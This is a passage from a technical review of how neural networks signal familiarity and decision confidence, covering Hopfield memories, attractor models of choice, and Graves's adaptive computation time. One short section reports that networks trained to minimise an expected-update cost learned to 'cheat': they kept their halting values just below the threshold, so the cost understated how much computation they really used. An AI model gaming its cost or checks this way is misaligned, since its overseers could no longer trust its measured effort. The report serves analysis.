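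### Equal activity in a true memory

In the paper on implicit check-bits, Hopfield instead tested whether a recall was correct by checking whether the active neurons were all equally active. This test does not depend on how long the network took to settle.

Hopfield's simulated network has 1,000 neurons, one for each of 20 possible properties in each of 50 categories. A memory has one property from each category, much as a description of a friend has one first name, one height and one nationality, so it consists of 50 active neurons. To store it, the network connects all 50 to one another. Each connection is either present or absent, so storing it again makes no difference. Inhibition that acts equally on all the neurons limits total activity. Hopfield stored 250 memories, which used 42% of the possible connections.

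He then tested ten memories by switching on the neurons for a few correct properties and letting the network run. With eight of the 50 properties, it completed all ten memories without error. With six it completed four of the ten, and with four it completed none. No other stored memory matched all four properties, so a better search method would have found the right one. The failed runs still settled, in states that were not memories, and so did ten runs from random starting points.

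The connections explain why activity is even in true memories and uneven in junk. In a true memory, each of the 50 active neurons has connections to the other 49. If they are equally active, they receive the same input and stay that way. In a junk state, some active neurons have more connections to the rest than others do, so they receive more input and become more active. The test doesn't depend on the size of the memory. Memories with more properties settle at a different level of activity, but the level is still the same for all their active neurons.

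Such a test also makes search possible. Hopfield started with four correct properties and tried each of the 20 possible properties in a fifth category, running the network once per guess. The correct guess led to the memory, and the other 19 led to junk. Of the 920 possible single guesses across all the unknown categories, 32 recovered the memory. A system could keep guessing until the activity comes out even, so its stopping rule would depend on the quality of the answer.

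Evenness is still an imperfect test, because some true memories settle unevenly and a false one could settle evenly. Eleven of the 250 memories differed from another memory in only one property. The network settled halfway between the two, so even a correct clue gave a slightly uneven pattern. Random variation of only 2% in the strength of the connections also made true memories noticeably uneven. Any isolated group of fully interconnected neurons settles evenly, whether or not Hopfield stored it. If several memories happened to create such a group, it would pass as a memory, although none appeared in his random starts.

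Hopfield mentions a second check that depends on the memories' content. Two of his memories used some of the neurons to spell the names "jessie" and "carlos." When recall failed, the letters that came back were all vowels. A brain area that encoded the spelling rules of English could reject a string like "ttrdih" without having stored any particular name, though it might accept "cantpo." This check works only if stored items share regularities, so a system that saved space by compressing its memories until they looked random could not use it.

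### Silence and synchrony

Hopfield's network can also be set up to give no answer. If each neuron needs input above a threshold to become active, the state in which all neurons are off becomes stable. Hopfield calls this the "I don't find anything" state. With a suitable threshold, the network still completed the memories from eight properties. It settled into the all-off state when it started from random points, or from seven properties that were typical of the stored memories but didn't come from any one of them.

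Silence is an easy signal to use, because any unit connected to the network stops receiving input from it. But silence means only that the network couldn't complete the clue, which can also happen with a weak clue to a real memory. When Hopfield used weak clues, a high threshold gave silence and a low one gave mostly junk.

The distinction matters for a larger system that searches many such networks, or modules, at once. In Hopfield's design, all modules receive the same clue, and corresponding neurons in each module send their output to a shared pool cell. If the clue is strong, every module without the memory goes silent, and the pool cells reproduce the activity of the module that has it. If the clue is weak, the threshold has to be low, and spurious activity from the other modules gets mixed in.

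Hopfield's solution relies on the timing of spikes, the brief pulses that real neurons send. Neurons that fire at the same rate and are weakly connected often synchronize. He imagines ten neurons for each property, all connected to the same pool cell. In a true memory, the whole module fires at one rate, so the ten neurons should synchronize. In a junk state, rates differ across the module, so their spikes should arrive at scattered times. A pool cell whose response to each spike fades quickly will fire only when many spikes arrive together, so it responds to true memories and mostly not to junk states. No part of the system has to calculate how even the activity is. The simulations modeled firing rates, not individual spikes, so this part of the design is a prediction.

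The pool cells illustrate his remark that a receiving area may be able to judge reliability when the sending area can't. A later section discusses what this implies for the choice between a self-contained signal and a monitor.

### Energy and firing rate

Some familiarity signals are available before a network settles, or even before its first update. One is the energy that Hopfield's networks lower as they run. For on-off neurons with a threshold of zero, the energy is minus half the sum of the inputs to all the neurons that are on. In the eight-neuron memory from the first section, the stored pattern 11110000 has an energy of −6, the damaged copy 11101000 has an energy of 0, and the unrelated pattern 11001100 has an energy of 2. A low value marks the familiar pattern immediately, although the reversed pattern 00001111, which was never stored, also has an energy of −6.

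Energy can distinguish familiar patterns from new ones even when a memory is too full to recall anything. Suppose 1,000 neurons with values of +1 and −1 store 10,000 random patterns by Hopfield's 1982 rule. In a stored pattern, each neuron receives an input of about 1,000 towards its correct value, plus noise from the other patterns with a standard deviation of about 3,200. This noise gives about 38% of the neurons an input with the wrong sign, so the network loses the pattern as soon as it runs. But the pattern's energy is about 500,000 lower than that of a typical new pattern. This gap is seven times the standard deviation of new patterns' energies, which is about 71,000, so an energy threshold would almost never confuse stored and new patterns.

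The same calculation suggests why Hopfield found that new and stored patterns initially change at different speeds in his overloaded memory. About half of the neurons in a new pattern receive an input that would flip them, compared with 38% in a stored one, so the new pattern should change faster at the start. This early difference carries much the same information as the energy. The total settling time may carry little of it, because new and stored patterns both settle into states that are not memories.

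Counting spikes is simpler than reading the energy, which requires the activity and input of every neuron. In *Familiarity Detection is an Intrinsic Property of Cortical Microcircuits*, Zhang, Ju and colleagues (2017) simulated randomly connected spiking neurons whose connections changed with use. After the network had processed a picture of a face, it responded more strongly to that face than to a new one. Each picture lasted half a second, and the network didn't have to reach a stable state. Larger networks could recognize more faces.

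Zemliak, Pipa and Nieters (2025), in *Continual familiarity decoding from recurrent connections in spiking networks*, tested both spike counts and synchrony as signals of familiarity. Their network of 100 neurons received a sequence of 500 patterns while its connections kept changing. About half of the patterns were repeats of the one shown a fixed number of steps earlier. After each pattern had driven the network for one second, a threshold on the number of spikes, or on how synchronized they were, classified the pattern as new or familiar. Networks tuned for one repeat interval also worked at others, though their accuracy declined gradually as the interval grew. The paper is inconsistent about which signal was better. It reports that synchrony was more accurate for the sparsest patterns under one learning rule, but also that spike counts were more accurate in all conditions.

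The meaning of these signals depends on how the network learns. A familiar pattern produces more spikes and more synchrony if neurons that fire together strengthen their connections, and less of both if they weaken them. The brain seems to respond in both ways. Zemliak and colleagues cite imaging studies in which things people have known for a long time increase a measure of brain activity, while things they have seen recently in an experiment reduce it. A readout that treats high activity as a sign of familiarity would therefore be right only when familiarity increases activity.

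None of these signals requires a device that detects settling. Spikes can be counted over a fixed period, and energy can be read immediately.

### Strange inputs that settle quickly

Psychologists call the ease of processing an input its fluency. Fluency is a plausible cue to familiarity, since practice makes most things easier to process. In an associative memory, settling time is a natural measure of fluency. But the memory settles quickly whenever the input is close to an attractor, even if that input has never occurred before.

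Hopfield asks whether "Silliam" is a name. He suggests that people answer by checking whether it brings a particular person to mind, since they probably don't search a list of names. But an error-correcting memory could easily turn "Silliam" into "William," and it should do so quickly because only one letter has to change. Both the retrieval of a real person and its speed would then wrongly suggest that "Silliam" is a name. The same problem should affect any settling model of lexical decision, the task of judging whether a string of letters is a word. A misspelling one letter away from a common word may settle sooner than a rare word spelled correctly.

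To avoid this mistake, the system has to compare the settled pattern with the original input. In Kanerva's memory, an exact copy of a stored word retrieves itself on the first read, and a cue with 20 errors probably needs only one more read. But the first read changes about 20 bits of the noisy cue and none of the exact copy. A part of the system that still has the original cue can detect this difference directly.

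Judging whether an input is familiar requires knowing where the network settles as well as how far it moves to get there. In the version of Hopfield's network with an all-off state, an input that resembles nothing in memory may also lead to fast settling, because the activity dies away. Settling time alone would then not distinguish that input from a familiar one.

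## Decision time and confidence in neural decision circuits

Too many things affect settling time in an associative memory for it to be a clean signal of familiarity. Decision-making is a better test, because experimenters can time a person's choice and ask how sure they are of it. People are usually surer of their faster choices. But an easy problem makes a choice both fast and likely to be right, so this correlation alone doesn't show that the brain uses decision time as information.

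### A contest between two populations

Attractor models of a two-way choice contain two populations of neurons, one for each answer. Berlemont, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Nonlinear neural network dynamics accounts for human confidence*, used such a model for people judging whether a striped patch tilts clockwise or counterclockwise. In their equations, the activity S of each population changes at the rate

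−S/τ + (1 − S) × γ × f(I)

The first term makes the activity decay, with a time constant τ of 100 milliseconds. The second builds it up, and has less effect as S approaches its maximum of 1. The function f(I) gives the firing rate that the population's total input I produces, and γ is a constant. The input includes 0.2609 times the population's own activity, minus 0.0497 times the other population's activity, plus background noise and a signal from the stimulus. The stimulus drives both populations, but it drives the one it favors more strongly, and the difference grows with the tilt.

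If the populations are equally active, the network is near a saddle. When one becomes slightly more active, the difference tends to grow, because that population excites itself more and inhibits the other more. The network then moves towards one of two attractors, each with one population highly active and the other nearly quiet. The model decides as soon as either firing rate crosses a threshold. This threshold is a confidence rule, and the model can reach it before the network has settled.

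A simplified version shows why weak evidence makes the contest longer. Let x be the lead of the correct population, and let it change at the rate kx + m, where m is the strength of the evidence. From a level start, the lead reaches a decisive size a after a time of

(1/k) ln(1 + ka/m)

With k and a equal to 1, this takes 2.4 time units for m = 0.1 and 4.6 for m = 0.01. The time to escape from a basin border follows the same logarithm, because evidence of strength m puts a level start a distance m/k from the border.

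Noise makes the outcome of the weaker contest less reliable. Suppose random pushes have the same effect as moving the starting point by about 0.07 in either direction. They seldom carry a state across the border from a distance of 0.1, but from a distance of 0.01 they do so almost half the time. The correct population wins 92% of the stronger contests and 56% of the weaker ones. (Noise also shortens the longest waits, so the average times differ less than the formula suggests.)

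### What the model reads as confidence

In the experiment, each patch appeared for a tenth of a second and was tilted by between 0.2 and 1.6 degrees. In some blocks of trials, participants then moved a slider to rate their confidence from 0 (a pure guess) to 9 (certainty). Berlemont and colleagues recruited nine people and analyzed the data from six. They excluded two who hadn't completed the experiment properly and one who was heavily biased towards one answer.

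The researchers fitted a separate network to each participant, using only average response times and accuracy. They defined the network's confidence as the difference between its two firing rates at the moment of decision. The higher rate is always at the threshold at that moment, so the difference depends on the lower rate. In slow decisions, the lower rate tends to end closer to the threshold, so confidence tends to be lower even though its calculation doesn't include the time taken.

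To convert this difference into a rating, the researchers matched its distribution to each participant's ratings. If a participant gave the top rating on 30% of trials, the 30% of simulated trials with the largest differences also got the top rating. The match between the two sets of ratings is therefore not evidence for the model. The evidence is that the simulations reproduced how each participant's response times fell and accuracy rose with confidence, even though these curves differed between participants. A rival model with mutual inhibition did worse, especially at high confidence.

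People responded about 2% faster after a high-confidence trial than after a low-confidence one, and the model reproduced this effect. In the model, an inhibitory signal pushes both populations back towards low activity after each decision, but the next stimulus arrives before they get there. After a confident "clockwise" decision, the leftover activity lies deeper in the clockwise basin, so another faint clockwise tilt produces a faster decision. Race models, in which the two populations don't interact, predict slower responses after confident choices when the answer changes.

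So a trace of how secure one decision was can affect the next decision without any readout. But the evidence for this mechanism is weak. The model predicts a difference only when the tilt is faint and the answer repeats the previous one. Participants showed a difference in that condition and not in the other three, but the p-value was 0.044. The benefit of repetition was also larger in the simulations, at about 17% compared with 3% in people. And the simulations don't reproduce the participants' tendency to have runs of slow or fast responses, which Berlemont and colleagues suspect comes from some higher-order process.

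### A third option

Berlemont and colleagues took their measure of confidence from Wei and Wang's *Confidence estimation as a stochastic process in a neurodynamical system* (2015), which modeled a monkey experiment from Kiani and Shadlen's *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons* (2009). The monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and earned a reward for a correct answer. On some trials they could instead choose a third target for a smaller but certain reward, and they did so more often when the motion was weak or brief. Kiani and Shadlen found that the neurons in the parietal cortex that represented the forming decision also encoded certainty about it.

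Wei and Wang simulated 2,048 excitatory neurons arranged in a ring by preferred direction, with 512 inhibitory neurons connected to all of them. The sure bet activates its own group of neurons on the ring, which competes with the groups for the two directions. If one direction has already won, its activity suppresses the sure-bet group, but if the two are still firing at similar rates, the sure-bet group can win. In one such trial, the two direction groups were firing at 32.5 and 33.6 spikes per second when the sure bet appeared. The probability of turning down the sure bet rises smoothly with the difference between these rates, although no unit calculates that difference. Wei and Wang define confidence as this probability.

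Confidence can rise or fall with time, depending on the task. When the experimenter fixes the viewing time, longer viewing lets the difference between the competing neural populations grow, so confidence rises. When the network ends the decision by reaching its own threshold, long decisions mostly come from weak motion, so confidence falls with time. A monitor that inferred confidence from elapsed time alone would therefore get the direction wrong in one of these tasks, unless it also registered what ended the viewing.

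Waiting can also raise confidence without improving the decision. In the simulations, the network chose the sure bet less often the later it appeared after the motion stopped, although accuracy hardly changed. Given enough time, one population wins clearly even when the evidence was poor. When Wei and Wang measured confidence 1.55 seconds after the motion began, it no longer increased with viewing time beyond about 0.4 seconds. So a decision network's state carries more information about the quality of its decision while the populations are still competing than after the network settles.

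### Adding time without adding evidence

Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen (2014) tested whether decision time itself contributes to confidence in *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time*. Six people judged whether dots were moving up or down, and answered when they were ready by looking at one of two horizontal bars. Where they looked along the bar showed how certain they were. They gave both answers with one eye movement, so they had no extra time to reconsider before rating their certainty.

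Participants were less certain when they took longer to choose, even at the same motion strength, and when the motion was weaker, even at the same response time. Both effects remained when the researchers repeatedly showed exactly the same sequence of dots. But brain activity varies even when the display doesn't, so the internal evidence might still have happened to be worse on the slow trials.

To separate time from evidence, the researchers inserted a "reverse pulse" into half of the trials with the weakest motion. The pulse played the preceding 160 milliseconds of dots backwards, which roughly canceled the evidence they had provided. None of the five participants in this experiment noticed anything unusual. The pulse lengthened their response times by 223 milliseconds on average. Accuracy didn't change detectably, and the pooled data would have revealed a change of 4.5 percentage points.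 But certainty fell by about as much as the longer response times would predict, and the drop was clear in four of the five participants.

This is the most direct evidence that people use decision time, or something closely tied to it, when they judge their own decisions, but it isn't conclusive. The pulse can't cancel noise in the brain, which continues to accumulate while the pulse plays. The researchers also didn't record neural activity, so they can't rule out that the pulse left the losing population more active at the end of the decision. That would explain the lower certainty even if people didn't track decision time. Running the same pulse through an attractor network would show whether this explanation is plausible.

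Kiani and colleagues explain their results with a model in which two accumulators race to a threshold. The accumulators' inputs are only partly opposed, so the choice is more likely to be correct when the loser's level is lower at the end of the race. If the inputs were exactly opposed, that level would add nothing, and time would be the only clue to difficulty. For the same loser's level, a later decision is less likely to be correct, because late decisions come more often from weak motion. A brain that learned this relationship from experience would judge its chance of being correct better by using both time and the loser's level. The participants could have learned it during the experiment, since they heard after every choice whether it was correct.

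Decision time can't fully explain confidence. Wei and Wang point out that if it did, each level of confidence would have its own range of decision times, but the ranges overlap widely. Hellmann, Zehetleitner and Rausch (2024) also argue in *Confidence Is Influenced by Evidence Accumulation Time in Dynamical Decision Models* that time has an influence.

The models differ most clearly on errors. In the models of Berlemont and colleagues and of Wei and Wang, confidence in wrong answers falls as the stimulus gets stronger, and Berlemont's participants showed this pattern. In the study by Kiani and colleagues, five of the six participants were surer of their errors when the motion was stronger. They were also surer of fast errors than of slow ones, as we would expect if people take speed as a sign of an easy problem even when they get it wrong. The difference in procedure might also explain the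 conflict. Berlemont's participants rated their confidence after responding, which gave them time to notice their mistakes, and Kiani and colleagues expected that a separate rating could weaken or even reverse their result.

### One circuit or two

In Wei and Wang's model, the circuit that makes the decision also produces the confidence. Insabato and colleagues had earlier proposed two attractor networks in *Confidence-Related Decision Making* (2010), where the second monitors the first and makes its own decision based on confidence in the first decision. A later thesis, *Neurodynamical theory of decision confidence*, reports neurons in the premotor cortex of monkeys that encode confidence, some by their firing rate and others by when they switch. It also proposes a model of the sure bet in which confidence comes from the random fluctuations of the decision neurons themselves.

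The two designs are more alike than they look. The two-circuit model still needs the deciding circuit to contain information about how secure its decision is, for the second network to read. The one-circuit model explains the monkey's bet, which is one more option in the same contest, better than it explains a person moving a slider, because a rating requires something to turn a difference in firing rates into a position on a scale. Wei and Wang themselves suggest that neurons in the pulvinar, a region deep in the brain, could be part of a downstream readout.

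In *Confidence through consensus*, Paz, Insabato and colleagues (2016) proposed instead that many loosely coupled modules make the decision together, and that confidence depends on how much they agree. No single module contains that information, so this model too needs a readout that compares the modules before confidence can affect behavior.

Recordings support the idea that the neurons that make a decision also carry information relevant to confidence in it. *A population representation of the confidence in a decision* (Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2025) reports recordings from groups of parietal neurons while monkeys judged moving dots. Shortly before the monkey reported its choice, the neurons linked to one of the targets carried information about whether the choice was correct. A simple race model wouldn't predict this, because the winner always finishes at the same threshold. But being able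 to decode accuracy from these neurons doesn't show that the rest of the brain does so.

Neural recordings don't settle whether the competition has attractors. *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* (2024) tracked individual decisions by recording hundreds of parietal neurons at once. A weighted sum of their activity behaved like a steady drift plus random steps, as in an accumulator. In a pure accumulator, a lead doesn't amplify itself, and there is no boundary between attractors where activity can linger. Weak evidence still slows decisions because the total takes longer to reach the threshold.

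### Detecting one's own errors

*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) classifies models by the information the confidence judgment uses. In a first-order model, the choice and the confidence come from the same signal. Suppose the signal averages +1 for rightward motion and −1 for leftward motion, with a standard deviation of 1. If the motion is rightward but the signal is −0.2, the model chooses left with 60% confidence. Its confidence can never drop below 50%, because any signal that favored the other answer would have changed the choice.

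A post-decisional model can detect its own errors because more evidence arrives after the choice. If a further signal of +1 comes in, the total becomes +0.8, and the model's estimated probability that its choice of left was correct falls to 17%.

A second-order model bases confidence on a signal that is separate from the one behind the choice, though the two are usually correlated. It evaluates its own decision much as it would evaluate someone else's, using the choice as evidence about the signal behind it, which the model can't observe. In one of Fleming and Daw's simulations, the confidence signal was neutral, yet confidence was still about 70% because the model also took into account how reliable its choices generally were. If the two signals are identical, the model becomes first-order and can no longer detect its errors.

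Fleming and Daw support the second-order model with an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, who asked people whether a word solved an anagram. Confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better when people gave the ratings after deciding than before. This fits the idea that people learn something from their own choice, but a post-decisional model might also explain it if those who decided first had longer to think about the word.

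Berlemont's model is first-order by this classification. The sign of the difference in activity gives the choice and its size gives the confidence, so the model can't represent certainty that its choice was wrong, though people can be certain of this. Berlemont's confidence scale ran from guessing to certainty, so participants couldn't use it to report that they were sure of a mistake, but they could press a separate key if they realized that they had hit the wrong one.

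In Fleming and Daw's second-order model, the confidence signal can be the same neural activity that drives the decision, measured at a later moment, or a noisy copy of it, so the model doesn't need a second brain area. The model leaves out decision time, but time could inform confidence as the choice does. A monitor that tracks time and has enough experience could judge a decision from its duration, without any access to the competition that produced it. The results of Kiani and colleagues are compatible with such a monitor.

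### When the threshold changes

Decision time is a useful clue only while the decision threshold stays roughly the same. In the simplified contest with m = 0.1, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.05 cuts the noise-free decision time from 2.4 units to 0.4. With the same noise as before, it also cuts accuracy from 92% to about 72%, because the contest ends before the evidence, though just as strong, has had much effect.

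People change their decision thresholds for many reasons. When Berlemont and colleagues asked for confidence ratings, participants became slower and more accurate, and the fitted networks needed higher thresholds. The threshold may also change during a single decision. Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, varied the cost of time to test whether people accept weaker evidence the longer they deliberate. If they do, a late decision could reflect a lower threshold as well as a hard problem. Response times also include the time needed to see the stimulus and move a hand or an eye, not just the time spent deciding.

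Time pressure could help to separate the two explanations of confidence. The difference between the two populations' firing rates can't be larger than the winner's rate, so the lower threshold used under time pressure limits how large the difference can get. If the brain bases confidence on this difference and doesn't adjust the scale, people in a hurry should become less confident. If it bases confidence on the time taken, again without adjusting the scale, they should become more confident, even though they make more mistakes.

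## Adaptive computation time and its learned halting unit

Graves's adaptive computation time (ACT) trains a recurrent network to trade some accuracy for speed by penalizing it for every update. People make the same kind of trade when they have to decide quickly.

### From halting values to an answer

The network receives a sequence of inputs, such as the letters of a text, and can update its state several times for each one. An extra input value is 1 for the first of these updates and 0 for the rest. Without it, the network couldn't distinguish two identical letters in a row from two updates on the same letter.

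The halting unit's output after update n, called the halting value, is

hₙ = σ(w · sₙ + b)

where sₙ is the state, w holds the unit's weights, b is a constant and σ is the sigmoid. The network stops at the first update, N, at which these values add up to at least 1 − ε, where ε is 0.01. A sigmoid never quite reaches 1, so without this small allowance every input would need at least two updates.

Suppose the halting values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The running totals are 0.1, 0.4 and 1.1, so the network stops at the third update. Because the total exceeds 1, the method replaces the last value with the remainder R, which is how far the total was below 1 before that update. Here R is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the three updates get weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

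The network's answer is the weighted average of the outputs from all three updates. If those outputs were 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the answer is 0.77, which the network didn't produce at any single update. The state it carries to the next input is also a weighted average. Graves assumes that averaging two states also averages what they represent, and adds that trained networks tend to put nearly all the weight on one update. The assumption can fail badly in a network with attractors, where the average of two opposite fixed points may be an undecided state.

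The ponder cost of the input is N + R, or 3.6 in this example. Training minimizes the network's error plus τ times this cost, where τ is a time penalty that the experimenter chooses. Graves notes that without the penalty, a network tends to keep running for as long as it can to avoid making errors.

The cost is discontinuous in the halting values. Any third value of 0.59 or more gives the same weights and the same cost of 3.6. At 0.58 the total is 0.98, so the network needs a fourth update and the cost jumps to 4.02. Training follows small changes in the loss, so it cannot use a jump. Graves therefore treats N as fixed and applies the penalty only through R. Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov (2017), in *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time*, consider the discontinuity a significant downside of the method.

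### What training compares

The halting values must always lead to weights that add up to 1. Raising an earlier value hₙ slightly therefore moves the same amount of weight from the last update to update n. Graves derives the effect on the training loss, per unit of increase in hₙ:

A × (yₙ − y_N) + B × (sₙ − s_N) − τ

Here yₙ and sₙ are the output and state at update n, and y_N and s_N are their values at the last update. A is how much the loss rises when the averaged output rises, and B is the same for the state carried over to the next input. Outputs and states are usually lists of numbers, so each product is usually a sum over the list. The penalty has a minus sign because a higher hₙ leaves a smaller remainder to penalize.

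If the correct answer in the example above is 1, the loss is −ln(answer), and no further input follows, the state has no effect on the loss. At an answer of 0.77, A is about −1.3. The first output is 0.4 below the last, which makes the first term +0.52. Subtracting a penalty of 0.01 gives a total of +0.51. Raising h₁ would therefore increase the loss, so training lowers h₁. If the first output had been 0.9, like the last, only the penalty would remain, the total would be −0.01, and training would raise h₁. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016), which applies the method to image recognition, also states that minimizing the ponder cost raises the earlier halting values and makes the computation stop sooner.

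So the halting unit learns whether more updates help with the task. If the network has reached a fixed point, more updates won't change its state or output, and training pushes the unit to stop. But training pushes just as hard when the activity is still changing in ways that don't affect the loss. On a task with a single input, the state comparison disappears, and only the output matters. Conversely, the unit could learn to keep the network running near a saddle, where a convergence rule may stop it too early, if a weighted sum can separate such states from finished ones.

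Training compares the updates within a run, but it never compares the last update with the ones that would have followed it. The halting value at the last update gets no correction, so the network can learn to run longer only by lowering the earlier values until the total takes more updates to reach the threshold. Only the training procedure can make the comparison, because it has the whole run available. After training, the unit has only fixed weights and the current state, so its halting value is a learned guess at how such a comparison would turn out. The unit also doesn't receive the running total as an input.

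Neumann, Stenetorp and Riedel (2016), in *Learning to Reason with Adaptive Computation*, question whether a single state is the best input for the halting unit. They suggest trying combinations of states, or the differences between them, which would show whether the activity was still changing.

A high halting value doesn't mean that the current state gives a good answer by itself, because training scores only the weighted average. Performance dropped when Figurnov and colleagues evaluated ACT networks by stopping as soon as a halting value exceeded 0.5 and using only that update's output. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, found a similar loss in language models whose halting units were trained on averaged states. Reading only the state at the stopping point lowered these models' accuracy by nearly as much as the gap between the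 smallest and the largest of them.

### How networks cheated on another cost

Graves also tried penalizing the expected number of updates, which looks more natural. This approach treats each halting value as the probability of stopping at that update if the network is still running, an interpretation that *PonderNet* (2021) later adopted. Networks trained this way learned to "cheat", as Graves puts it, by setting the first halting value just below the threshold, keeping the next ones at zero, and raising the value again only when they had finished.

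For example, a network with halting values of 0.98, 0, 0, 0 and 0.98 runs for five updates, because the total stays below 0.99 until the fifth. But it nominally has a 98% chance of stopping after the first update, so the expected number of updates is only about 1.08. The fifth update gets a weight of about 0.02 in the average. The networks compensated by producing much larger numbers at the last update than at the first, so the last update still dominated the answer. Graves's usual cost for the same run would be 5.02.

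In such a network, a halting value of 0.98 after the first update would be a poor sign that the computation was complete. The value's meaning depends on the loss the network was trained to minimize, and an observer who took it as a measure of readiness would judge the computation complete four updates too early.

### Parity, logic and sorting

Graves's simplest experiment was a parity task. The network received 64 numbers at once, of which between 1 and 64 were set to 1 or −1 and the rest to 0, and had to output whether the number of ones was odd. Without ACT, it could make only one update and was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT and a time penalty of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%.

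In successful networks with moderate penalties, ponder time rose roughly linearly with the number of nonzero inputs. When the penalty was too high, ponder time hardly varied and errors increased sharply on the harder inputs. At low penalties, networks that answered equally well had very different ponder times. Graves suspects that they learned to process the input in chunks of different sizes. If so, ponder time depends on the procedure a network happened to learn as well as on how hard the input is.

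In the logic task, each input required the network to apply between one and ten logical operations in sequence. ACT reduced the share of sequences with a mistake from about 20% to almost none when the penalty was 0.01 or less. Ponder time rose with the number of operations from five to ten, as expected. But it was surprisingly high for the easiest inputs, and some networks took more than ten updates to carry out a single operation. Graves suggests that the networks had learned one method for short inputs and another for long ones. Ranking these inputs by ponder time would therefore have placed some of the easiest among the hardest.

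Addition came closer to the ideal. Ponder time rose with the number of digits, and the most efficient networks needed about one more update per digit, much like a person doing long addition. In sorting, where the numbers arrived one at a time, ponder time jumped near the end of the list, presumably because the network did most of its comparisons there. ACT cut the error on sorting from about 12% to 6%, but the best networks needed roughly nine times as much computation.

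All these results depend on the time penalty. Graves had to search over a wide range of values for each task, and calls this sensitivity a weakness of the method. Neumann and colleagues also found that the best penalty changed when they changed the network. The same input can therefore have different ponder times in two networks solely because the experimenters set different penalties.

### Pauses in text

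Graves also trained networks to predict the next character in raw text from Wikipedia. Here ACT made little difference to accuracy, and ponder times were much shorter than in the other tasks. They still rose at the spaces between words, and rose further at commas and full stops.

The paper's detailed results don't fit the explanation that ponder time rises wherever the next character is hard to predict. The abstract could suggest this explanation, because it describes the pauses as falling on "harder-to-predict transitions". But the network paused at full stops, where the next character is easy to predict because it is almost always a space. Its ponder time also didn't increase at two ID numbers with essentially random digits, even though its predictions there were uncertain and often wrong.

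Both results make sense because training weighs the benefit of further updates against a time penalty. Further updates can't improve a guess at a random digit, so the penalty favors stopping. At a full stop, they can't improve the prediction of the next character much either, but they can change the state that the network carries into the next sentence. Graves similarly says that the uncertainty of a prediction shows how hard that prediction is, not how much the current input will matter later.

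Ponder time in this network is therefore closer to an estimate of whether more computation would help, and not a measure of uncertainty, which was high for the ID numbers. The evidence is limited, because the comparison with ID numbers comes from one stretch of text and one trained network. ACT also barely improved accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that the extra updates at full stops were useful.

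### The same number of updates for every input

ACT lets a network both make more than one update per input and vary the number of updates. Graves mostly compared it with networks that made a single update. Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto added the missing control in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018), a network that makes the same number of updates for every input and uses the last state rather than an average. They tested it on Graves's parity task and a version of his addition task, and counted a task as solved at 98% accuracy.

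| Network | Parity: training steps needed | Parity: average updates | Addition: training steps needed | Addition: average updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, penalty 0.1 | not solved | 1.00 | not solved | 1.01 |
| ACT, penalty 0.01 | 53,000 | 1.81 | 899,000 | 5.08 |
| ACT, penalty 0.005 | 356,000 | 2.03 | 988,000 | 6.74 |
| ACT, penalty 0.001 | 55,000 | 2.04 | not solved | 11.91 |
| Fixed, 2 updates | 22,000 | 2 | not solved | 2 |
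| Fixed, 3 updates | 49,000 | 3 | 997,000 | 3 |
| Fixed, 5 updates | 27,000 | 5 | 514,000 | 5 |
| Fixed, 8 updates | 26,000 | 8 | 576,000 | 8 |

The fixed networks did at least as well as ACT. Fojo and colleagues say the fixed networks also needed fewer updates, which is true for addition but not quite for parity, where the best ACT network averaged 1.81. The training times are harder to interpret. The table has one result per setting, whereas Graves trained 20 networks for each penalty. The jump from 53,000 to 356,000 steps between two similar penalties suggests chance played a large part. Graves's networks also solved addition at every penalty he tried, including 0.1 and 0.001. Fojo and colleagues used a higher learning rate and no parallel training, which may explain the difference.

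Even so, the control changes how to interpret Graves's parity result. If two updates are enough for any input with 1 to 64 nonzero values, the task doesn't require ponder time to grow with the number of values. Graves's networks took longer on inputs with more nonzero values because of the method they had learned. Their ponder time reflected how they processed the input rather than how much computation it needed.

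Other comparisons favor variable computation, usually by a small margin. Neumann and colleagues trained a network to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was right 82.7% of the time with ACT, compared with 76.2%, 81.7% and 81.0% with two, four and eight fixed steps. But they attribute at least part of ACT's advantage to averaging over several steps rather than to choosing when to stop. A simpler model without repeated steps reached 83.8%. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) compares ACT with three fixed updates, and its results suggest that varying the number of updates gives either more exactly correct answers or equally good ones with fewer steps.

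*RecurTrace* (2026) separates the benefit of more computation from the benefit of choosing how much to use for each question. Its language model, which runs the same layers in a loop, was tested on 2,400 mathematics questions. One loop gave 1,199 correct answers on average, and two loops for every question gave 1,313. A learned halting unit, required to run at least two loops, added another 53, so about two-thirds of the total improvement came from giving every question a second loop. Running sixteen loops for every question gave fewer correct answers than running one. The halting unit gave hard questions 3.10 loops on average and easy ones 2.50.

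The most carefully matched comparison is in Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*. Their image-recognition networks make five updates, produce a prediction after each, and give a weighted average of the five predictions as the final answer. One version learns a single set of weights for all images, while the other uses a small two-layer network that reads the activity at each update and sets the weights separately for each image. Both versions are trained with the same kind of penalty for relying on later updates. Butkus and colleagues trained 220 networks across eleven penalty strengths and found that the version that sets weights for each image was more accurate for the same average time.

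However, "time" in this study means how much the answer relies on later updates. The networks always make all five updates, and the weight of an early prediction depends partly on the scores of later ones, so the weights couldn't be used to stop the network early. The advantage shows that the activity contains usable information about which prediction to trust for a particular image, but not that a halting unit could have used it in time to save any updates.

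The measure responds only weakly to difficulty. When the researchers covered a fifth of each image with a gray square, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 67.7%, but average time rose only from 2.73 to 2.87 updates. Across 10,000 images, time also correlated modestly (0.30) with how long people took to classify the same image. Ambiguous images, which slow both people and networks, could explain some of this correlation, but it was still 0.21 among images that every person had labeled the same way. The networks' time therefore partly matches something in human processing other than disagreement about the answer.

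### Longer paths and larger mazes

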